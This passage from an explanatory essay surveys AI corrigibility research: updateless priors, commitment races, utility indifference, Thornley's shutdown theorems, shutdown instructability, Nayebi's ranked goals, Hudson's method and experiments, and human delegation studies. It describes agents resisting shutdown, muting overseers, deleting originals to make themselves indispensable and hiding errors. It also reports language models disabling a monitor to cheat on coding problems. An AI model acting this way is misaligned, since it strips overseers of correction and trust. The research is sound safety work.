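An updateless agent can stay neutral only about things its prior leaves open. The AI that starts with a million digits of pi refuses a bargain its owner would want, because its prior already contains the losing digit. Similarly, in the deployment example, if the agent's training data includes records of its own use, its prior may already contain the fact that the designer deployed it. Resisting is then worth 10 and complying 6 from the start, so even an updateless agent resists.

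A designer could instead give the agent a very broad prior with no information about our world. One candidate is the Solomonoff prior, which covers every world that a computer program could generate and gives more probability to those with shorter programs. Demski describes how this could go wrong. Some strange world might have a higher prior probability than ours, and powerful beings there might offer to promote human values in their world if the AI promotes alien values in most others, including ours.

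For example, suppose the prior gives our world a probability of 0.001 and the strange world 0.01. If the AI serves people here, it produces 100 units of human value. If it accepts the bargain, it produces nothing here but the beings produce 50 units there.

| Policy | Our world | Strange world | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve people here | 0.001 × 100 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Accept the bargain | 0 | 0.01 × 50 | 0.5 |

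The AI therefore abandons the people who built it. An agent that updates would soon notice that it is in our world and lose interest in the bargain, but an updateless agent keeps giving weight to the strange world however much evidence it gets. Demski doesn't think this bargain is especially likely, but he argues that strange worlds could plausibly outweigh ours in such a prior.

An AI that uses the human's prior accepts the bargain only if she would approve of it. Her prior can also make an updateless agent accept shutdown, for instance if she thinks it likely enough that all three functions in Yudkowsky's example are wrong.

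A real person's beliefs may not form a prior. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 percent chance of rain and a 50 percent chance of no rain, which add up to 110 percent. The AI could keep the first number, keep the second, or scale both down, which would put the chance of rain at 60, 50 or about 55 percent. If a decision depends on whether rain is more than 57 percent likely, it will depend on which correction the AI chooses.

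Her prior may also leave out things she has never thought of. If Ruth has never imagined a certain plant disease, her prior gives no probability to Karl finding it on her tomatoes. Every policy for that situation then gets the same score, so Karl can't use her prior to choose among them.

Wei Dai questioned whether an AI should use the human's prior. If probabilities measure something objective, such as how real each possible world is, he would want the AI to use its greater intelligence to find the correct ones. If they measure how much a person cares about each world, he might want the AI to use his own. He didn't know which view was right, and he was so confused about his own prior that he doubted an AI should adopt any of it uncritically.

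Demski replied that someone who knows they are confused will change their beliefs a lot when they hear good philosophical arguments. An AI that plans from their prior will allow for this, and may work hard to find such arguments. But he also said he believes in policy alignment only as far as he believes in updateless decision theory, "which is not entirely". He is unsure whether anyone should want their present prior fixed forever.

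### The designer's prior

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, distinguish the prior an agent uses from the prior people should use to judge it. In their model, a designer is uncertain about how the world works, what state it is in and which reward function represents her preferences. Earlier work, including the original paper on assistance games, usually attributes this kind of uncertainty to the agent.

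They argue that a prior the designer gives the agent is just another part of the agent's algorithm. It makes little sense for the designer to judge the agent by that prior, because the prior is one of the things she needs to judge. In Demski's example of the disputed plan, the AI expects the plan to be worth 7 and the human expects −11. When deciding whether to deploy the AI, the human should use her own figure. The fact that a policy looks best under the agent's prior is therefore no evidence that the agent is safe.

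The designer can't simply give the agent her own prior, because she doesn't yet know which program would express it. Marklund and colleagues distinguish her incomplete knowledge of the world from her *specification uncertainty*, which she has because she hasn't had time to write down precisely what she knows and wants. They assume that she could describe her preferences in full if she had enough time, so all her uncertainty about the reward function is specification uncertainty. But if Berlin was right that some values are incommensurable, she couldn't describe them in full however much time she had.

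### Uncertainty about mathematics

The agent's uncertainty about the digit of pi is an example of *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about something that already follows from what the agent knows. The agent can find the digit by calculating for longer, without observing anything.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in decision theory, explains why this makes updateless choice much harder. In the simple models where updatelessness is well defined, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start and learns only by observing the world. Its earliest version is therefore as capable as any later one, and can work out a complete policy that later versions can follow without thinking.

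A real agent gets better at mathematics as it runs, so its early version can't work out a response to every theorem a later version might prove. The early version can only choose a program for the later one to run, without fully understanding what that program will do. Garrabrant therefore sees logical updatelessness as a delegation problem, in which a limited agent has to get a more powerful one to act on its behalf. Corrigibility is a problem of the same kind, with a human as the limited agent and an AI as the powerful one.

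This weakens the hope that updatelessness would produce deference. The early version of the agent has the same difficulty with its later self that an overseer has with an AI, so a designer would first have to solve a problem very similar to the original one.

Demski proposed a partial solution in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. It uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. An early stage of the inductor chooses a policy for a later, better-informed stage to follow. In the case of the box with $10 or $1,000, the early stage hasn't yet computed what Omega will do, so it can still treat the AI's choice as evidence about the contents. It chooses the policy of taking half, and the AI gets $500.

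The designer still has to decide how early the early stage should be. If it has already calculated the 500,000th digit of pi, it will refuse to pay Omega, but if it has calculated almost nothing, it may not understand what its policies would lead to. Demski says that making an agent updateless enough will solve almost any decision problem, but an agent that is too updateless behaves absurdly. The early stage also chooses among programs without understanding how they work, and Demski would prefer policies whose structure makes them legible.

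He speculates that policy alignment might avoid this difficulty, because the AI would plan from the human's perspective and wouldn't need an ignorant version of itself. A person who knows a hundred digits of pi is already uncertain about the 500,000th, and she also understands what money and bridges are. But planning from her perspective brings back all the problems with using her prior.

### Learning or commitment

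Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that no choice of prior removes a basic trade-off. An agent can benefit from acting on a fact it learns, but it can then no longer coordinate with the versions of itself that would have learned something else.

If the agent knew exactly when it would need each fact, it could have both benefits. Suppose it expects to need the trillionth digit of pi only for a television quiz. It could commit to calculating the digit during the quiz and then forgetting it, and could still accept Omega's bargain. In practice, an agent rarely knows which situations it will face or which facts will matter in them.

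Soto thinks bargains like Omega's are common when agents deal with each other. Suppose two agents are negotiating, and each can be moderate or aggressive.

| | Other agent is moderate | Other agent is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is moderate | 2 each | 0 for the agent, 4 for the other |
| Agent is aggressive | 4 for the agent, 0 for the other | −10 each |

An agent that waits to see what the other does will give in to an aggressive opponent, because 0 is better than −10. An opponent that knows this can exploit it. The agent might therefore commit to aggression before it learns anything about its opponent. If the opponent waits with probability *p*, committing is worth 4*p* − 10(1 − *p*). Waiting is worth 2*p*, assuming that two waiting agents settle on being moderate. Committing is better if *p* is above 5/6, or about 83 percent.

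If both agents begin with *p* = 0.9, each expects 2.6 from committing and 1.8 from waiting, so both commit and get −10. Researchers call this a commitment race. Thinking about the opponent can put an agent at a disadvantage, because it might work out that the opponent will be aggressive and then give in. The agent therefore has a reason to commit early, when it knows very little.

Soto argues that if an agent learns everything and then decides which information to use, its opponents can exploit any dependence of that decision on what the agent has learned. If there is no such dependence, the agent is updateless.

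Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because in his view learning means responding to new information as one's past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said that his own argument is about what the agent lets its actions depend on. The agent has to decide this from its prior, and agents with different priors will decide differently and may fail to coordinate.

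Another commenter proposed that agents should update on the results of their own calculations but not on what they observe. Such an agent would pay Omega after a coin toss but not after calculating a digit of pi, and it would never have a reason to avoid thinking. The commenter accepted the losses in cases like the pi example, which seems reasonable if such cases are rare. Soto doubts that they are rare in bargaining, where other agents might exploit an agent that always updates on its calculations.

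Others suggested that an agent should sometimes fight back against an opponent that has committed to aggression. With the payoffs above, an opponent that could have had 2 by cooperating does worse on average by being aggressive if the agent fights back more than one time in seven. Soto likes this idea but points out that it depends on both sides having similar ideas of fairness. An opponent that thought the agent's demands were unfair might punish the agent for making them.

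*Open-minded updatelessness* is a compromise that Soto describes as a search for partial commitments that look beneficial given what people currently know about game theory. He thinks it is useful but doesn't remove the trade-off, though other researchers still debate this. He also expects many kinds of learning to be safe in practice, so he doesn't claim that commitment races are inevitable.

An agent that commits early also decides early how it will respond to its overseer. This is dangerous for her if the agent's prior about her was wrong, because it will respond to any new evidence she shows it only as it planned to under that prior.

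### Coordinating versions with different goals

The versions of an updateless agent discussed so far all have the same goal and differ only in what they know. Vladimir Nesov, who introduced counterfactual mugging, points out that versions of a corrigible agent also differ in their goals. A corrigible agent learns its goal from the world, including the people in it, so versions that have learned different things will have different goals.

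For example, suppose an agent doesn't yet know whether its overseer wants flowers or vegetables, and thinks the two are equally likely. Omega offers it a bargain. If the agent learns that she wants vegetables, it must give up 1 kilo of them. In return, if it learns that she wants flowers, Omega will give her 50 extra flowers.

An agent with one fixed goal could decide by comparing the gain with the loss. Here, the version that learns its overseer wants vegetables has to give some up for flowers that the overseer doesn't want. The version that would benefit has a different goal, so the bargain is more like a trade between two people.

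Nesov suggests that the less-informed agent could coordinate its better-informed versions. It would use game theory to find an agreement among them, and they would form a coalition whose members follow the agreement. A version could also leave the coalition and stop listening to its less-informed self. Nesov thinks this might be a natural way to limit how updateless the agent is. The agent would not be locked into its prior forever, because it could stop following it once it had learned enough.

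This is only a sketch. A formal definition would need a rule for which goal an agent should infer from a given state of knowledge, and designers of value learners don't know how to write that rule. It would also need a way to compare gains and losses across versions with different goals, such as an exchange rate between flowers and vegetables. Game theorists have several solutions to bargaining problems, but these solutions don't always give the same answer.

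The definition would also have to specify when a version may leave. If a version can leave whenever the agreement no longer suits it, the one that learned about the vegetables will refuse to pay, and the coalition achieves nothing. But if no version can ever leave, the agent is again following a fixed prior.

Finally, someone would have to prove that the resulting agent cooperates with shutdown. Nesov expects a corrigible agent to protect the information that defines its goal, because without that information it can't work out what to do. That gives the agent a reason to preserve its overseer, or at least a record of her, but not necessarily a reason to let her switch it off.

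## Can deference be required by rule?

In the off-switch game, an agent defers because it is unsure what people want. Under policy alignment, it defers if the overseer's beliefs and values favour deference. Designers could instead give the agent a rule that makes it defer regardless of what it believes.

Suppose an AI assistant is moving a dental clinic's 1,000 patient records to a new server. After it has moved 500, Ines, the clinic's manager, orders it to stop. A rule for deference affects both how the assistant responds to the order and what it does earlier, such as whether it mutes her messages.

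A common complaint about such rules is that the agent obeys the order and ignores the wish behind it. Ines wants her records to be safe, but if the assistant stops as soon as she tells it to, they may be left half on each server, and her receptionist may be unable to use either half.

### Five requirements

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the term "corrigible" in 2015, in a paper also titled *Corrigibility*. They wanted an agent that would:

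- shut down when people press a shutdown button
- not prevent them from pressing it
- not press it itself or cause them to press it
- make sure that any agents it creates are corrigible too
- otherwise pursue its normal goal

Meeting all five at once is hard. Suppose the assistant scores 10 if it finishes and 0 if it stops halfway, and there is a 30 percent chance that Ines will order it to stop. It could mute her messages first, but the time this takes would lower its score for finishing to 9.

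If the assistant is free to ignore the order, it does so and scores 10. If its designers force it to obey any order it receives, it mutes the messages, because muting them is worth 9 and leaving them on is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. If the designers offer it 20 for stopping, it does best by alarming Ines until she orders it to stop.

The designers could offer the assistant exactly 10 for stopping, the amount it loses by stopping. Leaving the messages on is then worth 10 whatever Ines does, so the assistant has no reason to mute them or to provoke her. This method is called utility indifference. Carey and Everitt (2023) explain in *Human Control* that such an agent plans as if no stop order could arrive. The assistant therefore has no reason to keep the stop mechanism working, or to make sure the copying programs it launches will stop too.

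Under a later variant, causal indifference, the agent plans for both possibilities but treats their probabilities as outside its control. The assistant would then launch only programs it could stop. But it would still have no reason to tell Ines that the new server is reporting errors, which she needs to know to decide whether to stop it.

### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has shown that the difficulty goes beyond these particular methods. Given any two outcomes, an agent with complete preferences either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. To not care whether the stop order comes, the assistant would have to be indifferent between stopping halfway and finishing. But a useful assistant prefers moving all 1,000 records correctly to moving 999 correctly. If it were indifferent between stopping and each of these results, it would also have to be indifferent between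 1,000 and 999. In most cases, it will therefore either want the order to come or want to avoid it.

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley proves three theorems showing that agents that meet innocuous-looking conditions of this kind will often try to prevent the button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed. They will do so even if they must give up some of their score, and more patient agents will give up more. Suppose the assistant scores 1 point for every hour it runs. If each hour counts half as much as the one before, all the hours ahead are worth 2 points to it, so it would give up at most 2 points to avoid a certain shutdown. If each hour counts 99 percent as much as the one before, they are worth 100 points, and it would give up as many as 100.

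In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes giving up complete preferences. Thornley's agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. It prefers 1,000 records by evening to 999 by evening, but has no preference between 500 by noon and 1,000 by evening. Raising the noon figure to 501 doesn't make the agent prefer the noon trajectory, so its lack of preference isn't indifference.

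| | Records moved if it stops at noon | Records moved if it runs until evening |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her messages on | 500 | 1,000 |
| Mutes her messages | 480 | 980 |

Muting makes the noon stop less likely, but the agent ignores this. It compares the options at each length, finds muting worse at both, and leaves the messages on.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) objects that such an agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. Suppose the order is due at noon and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting lost. If the assistant spends its last few minutes tidying up, it leaves 500 usable records at noon, or 800 by evening if the order is lost. If it carries on, it leaves 400 at noon, or 1,000 by evening. An assistant that weights the two run lengths equally, whatever their probabilities, values tidying up at 650 and carrying on at 700. It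 therefore carries on, although this will almost certainly leave the clinic with 100 fewer usable records.

So Thornley's agent has no motive to resist the order, but it also has no particular reason to find out why Ines sent it. If it cares what state her records are in when it stops, that can only be because of its preferences among trajectories that end at noon.

### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt put some of the wish into the rule itself. In their model, the agent first makes a decision that may influence the human, who then decides whether to request a shutdown. Finally, the agent decides whether to comply. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

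- *Obedience*: if the human requests a shutdown, the agent and everything it has launched shut down with probability 1. This must hold even in situations where she wouldn't actually make the request.
- *Vigilance*: the agent makes sure that she requests a shutdown whenever her information implies that letting it continue is worse for her than stopping it.
- *Caution*: shutting the agent down has an expected utility of at least zero for her, where zero is a neutral result.

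A shutdown instructable agent provably never makes the human worse off than neutral on average. Whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, the human requests a shutdown and the agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The human's expected result is therefore at least as good as if the agent always shut down, and caution guarantees that the expected result of always shutting down is at least zero.

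Suppose the clinic's new server has a 40 percent chance of being faulty. Finishing the move is worth +10 to the clinic if the server is sound and −20 if it is faulty. Stopping is worth 0 if the assistant has kept the original records, but −25 if it has been deleting them as it goes.

| What the assistant does | Condition it breaks | What happens if the server is faulty | Clinic's expected result |
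|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the originals, reports errors and obeys | None | Ines stops it | 6 |
| Hides the errors | Vigilance | Ines lets it finish | −2 |
| Deletes the originals | Caution | Ines lets it finish, because stopping is worse | −2 |
| Ignores her order | Obedience | It finishes anyway | −2 |

An assistant that deletes the originals can do harm even if it is honest and perfectly obedient, because it has made itself indispensable. A shutdown-instructable assistant copies the records, leaves the originals in place and tells Ines about the errors. If she then orders it to stop, it can do so at once, and she still has all her records.

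An alternative is an agent that shuts down whenever the human's values call for it, whether or not she asks, which Carey and Everitt call *shutdown alignment*. Such an assistant might work out from Ines's old emails that she would be better off if it finished its task, and rightly ignore her order to shut down. But if she had changed her mind since writing them, or simply wanted it to obey, ignoring the order could leave her worse off.

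They prove that obedience and vigilance are each necessary, and together sufficient, to rule this out. An agent with both leaves the human at least as well off as a shutdown would, even if her values and requests had been different, provided that the change doesn't make her less vigilant. They answer the complaint by arguing that an agent should follow a well-informed order even when it thinks it knows the wish, because it may be wrong or the wish may change.

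Uncertainty can make the two approaches converge. If an agent is cautious, controls its own shutdown, doesn't always shut down and is sufficiently unsure of the human's values, it can be shutdown aligned only by keeping her vigilant and obeying the orders she actually gives.

Nobody knows how to build shutdown instructability into an agent without already knowing what people value. Carey and Everitt give an algorithm that pursues any goal subject to the three conditions, but two of these, vigilance and caution, refer to the human's true utility function. They point out that designers who had that function could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for instructions. They suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan, or penalties for actions that are hard to reverse. These may fall short because the agent must ensure vigilance with probability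 1.

The definition also permits some manipulation. It would allow an agent to cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, because on balance they would still be better off letting it continue. It also isn't always clear what counts as shutting down. Switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and it could be useless if the system has handed its work to other agents.

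### Ranked goals

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to avoid relying on the human's utility function. The agent's score has five parts, in order of priority:

1. *Deference*: +1 if the agent proposes an action and waits for the human's decision, and −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off.
2. *Access to the switch*: a penalty of up to 1 for changing the probability that the off switch works.
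3. *Truthfulness*: +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact*: a penalty of up to 1 for changing how achievable a range of other goals are.
5. *The task*: a score between −*B* and *B*.

The agent maximises a weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that no gain on a lower-weighted part can make up for a loss on a higher-weighted one. Suppose *B* is 10 and the weights are 200, 80, 60, 50 and 1. The agent gains 400 points on the first part by waiting instead of acting. The other four parts together can change its score by at most 80 + 120 + 50 + 20 = 270, so it always waits.

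With these goals, the assistant proposes each batch of records to Ines and moves it only if she agrees. When she says no after the fifth batch, the assistant stops. Nayebi proves that the best policy in a one-round game meets all the 2015 requirements except the one about new agents, which doesn't arise in a single round.

This holds no matter how the two players' information differs, so it also covers the File Deletion Game, where the best policy was to run legacy code without asking. Nayebi's agent would wait instead, but it can also send messages, so the user would lose nothing if the agent told her which type of code it had.

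Obedience alone doesn't guarantee a good result. Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible but harmful, or beneficial but not corrigible. To show that people benefit from an agent with these five goals, he assumes vigilance and caution and applies Carey and Everitt's theorem. The proof therefore relies on assumptions about the overseer and the situation to connect the overseer's orders to what the overseer wants.

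The truthfulness score doesn't ensure vigilance, because an agent that stays silent says nothing false. If the task score counts only records moved, the assistant can ask permission for the next batch without mentioning the error messages from the new server. It has a reason to mention them only if the task score is higher when Ines knows about them.

A real agent would have to learn the five scores from data and would make mistakes. Nayebi proves that the probability of a failure in one round is at most

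(*e* + 4*m*) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃),

where *e* is how far the agent's planning falls short of the best policy, *m* is the largest error in its estimate of the total score, and the three Δs are safety margins that depend on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, and if the smallest avoidable side effect has a low-impact penalty of 0.5, the margins are 210, 50 and 5. An error of 0.1 in the score then allows a failure probability of up to 9 percent, and an error of 1 allows up to 90 percent, although the score has a range of 670 points. Wider gaps give a better ratio. But *m* is the largest error over everything that could happen, so an agent that is accurate on average might still fail in an unusual situation.

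The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker. Each margin must be larger than anything the agent could gain or lose in later rounds. Because of how the margins depend on the weights, this is possible only if each round counts for less than one eleventh as much as the round before, so the assistant would give little weight to anything beyond the next batch. The limit on the probability of failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. If each round counts for one twentieth as much as the one before, the limit is about 168,000 times as high over five rounds as over one. The accompanying guarantee of benefit holds only if every round earns the highest possible task score and the agent makes no errors.

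Nayebi requires every copy or successor of an agent to inherit the same five scores. An attacker could still overwrite them. He also proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever misbehave, though it is feasible to check for misbehavior within a limited number of steps.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's method starts from any goal and changes how the agent pursues it. It first lets the agent refuse a stop order without losing anything, so that the agent never needs to mute Ines or disable a switch, and then removes the agent's reason to refuse.

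Each action now comes in two versions, one in which the agent would accept a stop order and one in which it would refuse. The agent predicts how well each action would serve its original goal *if it refused*. That prediction is its reward for either version, plus a small bonus δ for the version that accepts:

reward = *Q*(action, refusing) + δ if the agent accepts.

*Q* is the total score the agent expects under the original goal. The agent receives the reward as soon as it chooses, before it acts, and gives no weight to anything that happens later. It can still plan ahead because *Q* is a long-range prediction.

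| | Value under the original goal | Reward with δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves messages on, would refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Leaves messages on, would accept | 7 | 11 |
| Mutes messages, would refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Mutes messages, would accept | 9 | 10 |

The assistant leaves the messages on and stops when the order arrives, even in the middle of a batch. It also has no reason to provoke an order, because it gets the bonus whether or not one arrives.

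Hudson proves that this works for every goal that places no value on the agent's own goals. Until an order arrives, the new agent achieves the original goal as well as the original agent would. The proof assumes that an action has the same results whatever the goals of the agent that takes it. It therefore doesn't cover people or predictors who treat an agent differently because of its goals, such as the designer who deploys only agents she expects to comply. Hudson expects that in practice a corrigible agent would benefit from such treatment, because people would cooperate with it more readily.

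If blocking orders doesn't lower an agent's score, the agent is indifferent between blocking them and not, so Hudson advises making any disruption of the stop mechanism lower the score at least slightly. But sometimes blocking orders helps with the task. If muting the messages made copying faster and raised the score for finishing to 10.5, the assistant would mute them. It would still count as corrigible under Hudson's definition, because it would do the same if orders had no effect. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent a shutdown as a side effect, and suggests combining the method with incentives for caution.

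The complaint about orders and wishes applies strongly here. The assistant plans as if it will always be able to finish. Suppose deleting the originals as it goes is worth 10, and keeping them, which is slower, is worth 9.5. The assistant deletes them. If it is ordered to stop halfway through, it obeys and leaves half the records on each server.

Hudson argues that designers can use the agent's original goal to deal with harm from shutdown and to keep the human informed. To deal with the harm, they would have to penalise the agent for every moment in which a stop would do damage. A penalty for damage after a stop would have no effect, because the agent's prediction assumes that it refuses to stop.

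New agents are a further difficulty. Hudson's extended version penalises creating agents that aren't corrigible, but it needs a list of the actions that create them, and he doesn't give a general definition of those actions.

### Hudson's experiments

In the first experiment, an agent in a small simulated grid had to cross two tiles to reach its goal. Each tile had a 90 percent chance of triggering a shutdown. One used the designated channel, which the agent was supposed to accept, and the other didn't. The agent could press a button to disable either tile. Hudson trained 64 agents with each method. With both tiles active, the results were:

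| Method | Accepted the designated shutdown | Disabled the designated tile |
|---|---|---|
| Hudson's method | 89% | 3% |
| Ordinary training | 6% | 11% |
| Reward of 128 for accepting | 9% | 11% |
| No ability to refuse | 0% | 63% |

The signal came only 90 percent of the time, and Hudson's agents accepted it almost every time it came. The agents that couldn't refuse it mostly disabled the tile, just as an assistant that has to obey mutes its incoming messages.

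The comparison probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Reaching the goal was worth only 32, so an agent that had fully learned about the reward of 128 would have accepted every shutdown. These agents rarely did, which suggests that they hadn't trained for long enough. Learning was easier for Hudson's agents because they received their bonus for every accepting action, even when no signal came.

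In the second experiment, agents collected ripe and unripe fruit. If they picked unripe fruit under supervision, they usually received an update that would make them avoid unripe fruit from then on. Agents that couldn't refuse the update learned to avoid the supervised fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked an average of 0.3 pieces of supervised fruit, compared with 7.8 for agents with ordinary training, and they also picked fewer pieces of ripe fruit. Hudson's agents didn't avoid the supervised fruit, and they accepted 95 to 98 percent of updates. Agents given a large reward for accepting did almost as well where fruit was plentiful, but accepted only 74 percent of updates where it was scarce.

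Hudson also gave three language models coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it caught them cheating. When the models were given a command to disable the monitor, they used it 73 percent of the time. When a prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor but not to actually do it, they used the command 1 percent of the time. Because that prompt tells the models to leave the monitor on, the drop is mainly evidence that they follow instructions. It doesn't show what a model would do after training on Hudson's reward.

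### Scoring the wish directly

Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, tried to express the wish itself as a formula. He scores an agent by how well it serves whatever values its principal might have had, whereas policy alignment uses only the values she has.

In a simplified version, Ines may want the clinic's records moved or left alone, and she orders a stop only if she wants them left alone. Moving them is worth 10 to her if she wants them moved and −10 if she wants them left alone. Leaving them is worth 0 in either case. For each wish, the score is the value of what happens when she acts on that wish, minus the value of what would have happened if she had acted on the other one.

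An assistant that obeys the stop order scores 10 − 0 = 10 for the first wish and 0 − (−10) = 10 for the second. An assistant that always finishes scores 0 for both, even if Ines wanted the records moved, because her wishes don't affect what it does. The stop order matters here only because it lets her wishes affect the result.

Harms called the property he had formalised "faux" corrigibility, and the simplified version shows one way the assistant can score highly without serving Ines well. It can raise its score by making every decision irreversible. Suppose that after a stop order it makes sure nobody can ever move the records, and that without one it moves them permanently. If either result would be worth −100 to Ines had she wanted the opposite, the scores rise to 110 and 100. She gets the same results as before when she gives the right order, but a mistaken order would now be a disaster.

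## Do human organisations behave as the games assume?

In the clinic example, Ines is the assistant's only boss. She wants what is best for the clinic and doesn't worry about who will get the blame if the move goes wrong. In a real clinic, the assistant might also get orders from the dentists who own the practice, and Ines might take two days to reply to a question.

Most of the games make assumptions that an organisation may not satisfy:

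- There is one overseer.
- The agent knows whose orders count.
- The overseer and the agent want the same outcome, or nearly so.
- Asking the overseer takes little time or money.
- The overseer cares only about the outcome, and not about a career, blame or being in charge.

Economists have tested some of these on people, mostly by paying students to play bosses and subordinates.

### Bosses who keep control

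In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) turned Aghion and Tirole's model of authority into a computer game. A boss and a subordinate had to pick one of 36 cards. One card lay face up and paid each of them 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one was the boss's favourite, one was the subordinate's, and 33 paid nothing. Each player chose an effort level from 0 to 100, which was the percentage chance of learning what every card was worth. An effort of 100 cost 25 points, and an effort of 50 cost about 6.

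The boss started with the right to pick the card, but she could give that right to the subordinate before either of them made any effort. A player's favourite card always paid that player 40 points, and Fehr and colleagues varied how much it paid the other player.

| Boss's points from his favourite | His points from her favourite | Should she delegate? | How often bosses delegated | Average points if she kept control | Average points if she delegated |
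|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | No | 16% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 20 | No | 14% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 35 | 35 | Yes | 36% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | Yes | 43% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

Bosses mostly kept control, even when they should have delegated. In the last version, those who delegated earned 45 percent more than those who didn't. Some of that gap could reflect differences between the two groups, but the model also predicts a gain of about 10 percent from delegating.

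Pessimism about subordinates doesn't fully explain why bosses kept control. Fehr and colleagues asked bosses how much effort they expected from their subordinates. By those expectations, in 92 percent of the cases in which a boss kept control in the last version, she would have earned more by delegating and then choosing her own effort sensibly. In 75 percent, she would have earned more by delegating even if she had then made no effort. Practice helped only a little. In sessions with 50 rounds and a larger gain from delegating, bosses still delegated only 56.5 percent of the time in the second half.

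Part of the reason seems to be that people dislike being overruled. A boss who delegated and then learned what the cards were worth had to watch her subordinate pick his favourite. She earned as many points as a boss who learned nothing, but she was less likely to delegate in the next round. Fehr and colleagues suggest that bosses want to avoid the regret of knowing they could have had their own favourite.

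Other predictions were largely accurate. Players who were in charge and knew the cards nearly always picked their own favourite. Bosses who had kept control but learned nothing followed their subordinate's recommendation 94 percent of the time. So these people deferred to a better-informed player, but many wanted to keep the right to overrule that player.

Authority also changed how hard people worked, by more than the model predicts. Players in charge made too much effort and subordinates too little, with 30 to 50 percent of subordinates making none. Among bosses who had delegated, the most common effort level was zero. If overseers of machines behave similarly, a person who hands over a decision may stop keeping track of it, and will then find it hard to judge when to take it back.

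The 504 participants were mostly students in Zurich, and a boss who delegated couldn't change her mind before the card was picked. An overseer with an off switch can change her mind, so she might be less reluctant to delegate.

### The price of deciding for oneself

A boss might make a decision herself rather than delegate it because she expects to choose better, dislikes risk or doesn't trust her subordinate. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) separates these motives from the value of deciding for its own sake.

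The person in charge of a project states the least effort she would require from someone else before letting him run it. If she says 60, then at exactly 60 she doesn't mind which of them decides. Each option amounts to a gamble with its own chance of success and payoffs. The experimenters later ask her to value both gambles without telling her where they came from. If she values the gamble from deciding herself at 100 points and the other at 117, she was willing to give up 17 points to stay in charge.

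On average, participants valued the gamble from delegating 16.7 percent more highly than the gamble from deciding themselves. Most of them put a positive value on deciding, and the pattern appeared in all ten versions of the game. The value rose with the stakes, so it would not become negligible in an important decision. It was also higher when the two players' interests were closer, which is when delegating makes most sense.

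Valuing being in charge could change what a person wants from an agent in an off-switch game. In the File Deletion Game, always waiting for the user is worth 1 and the best policy is worth 1.75. If being in charge adds 16.7 percent, always waiting rises to about 1.17, so she should still let the agent run legacy code without asking. But in the version with three operating systems, where she can see the whole version number, always waiting is worth about 1.17 and the best policy is worth 1.33. The same increase raises always waiting to 1.36, so she would rather have the agent ask every time. An agent that has learned only what she wants done with her files will sometimes act without asking when she would rather be asked.

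It isn't clear that people would pay as much to keep a decision from a machine, and the answer may depend on why they value deciding. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, repeated and refined the experiment in France and Japan, and found that neither a wish for power over others nor a wish for independence from them explained the result. A doctoral thesis, *On the economic value of decision rights* (2023), found that people who valued decision rights more also had a stronger preference for self-determination. If self-determination is the main motive, people could also value keeping decisions from machines, since letting a machine decide would still mean giving up the choice.

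### Advice from someone with other interests

Garber and colleagues showed that an agent can always wait if it can tell the human everything it has seen. Their proof assumes the agent and the human share a payoff. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) studied what people do when they share a payoff only some of the time.

A manager and a worker have to choose project A, B or C. Only the worker knows which of four situations they are in. In three of them, both want the same project. In the fourth, A pays the manager 120 and the worker 10, C pays the manager 10 and the worker 120, and B pays each of them 80. The manager can keep the decision and receive a message from the worker, or she can let him decide. If she lets him decide, she can also rule out some of the projects.

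This resembles giving an AI agent a list of actions that it may take without asking. The best list depends on how likely the conflict is. If a self-interested worker picks from the list, the manager's expected payoffs are:

| Probability of conflict | A, B and C allowed | A and B allowed | Only A allowed | Managers who allowed the best number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 72.5 | 67.5 | 50 | 66% |
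| 40% | 60 | 70 | 64 | 64% |
| 60% | 43.3 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 42% |

The last column comes from rounds in which managers had to delegate. They gave workers less freedom as conflict became more likely, as the theory predicts, though when the chance of conflict was 60 percent, slightly more managers allowed two projects than allowed one.

When managers could also keep the decision, they did so in 63 to 71 percent of cases. In earlier rounds, where the experimenters imposed each arrangement, managers had earned significantly more by listening to the worker and then deciding than by delegating when the chance of conflict was 40 percent. The difference was not significant at the other two levels. Keeping the decision was therefore not the same mistake that Fehr and colleagues found.

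The workers, who were half of the 466 participants, nearly always told the truth when interests coincided, which made their advice worth having. When interests conflicted, they admitted it in only 2 to 12 percent of cases and otherwise mostly pretended to be in one of the other situations. They lied mainly when they stood to gain from it. An overseer who relies on an agent's reports is therefore most at risk of being misled when the agent wants something different from her, which is also when she most needs to stop it.

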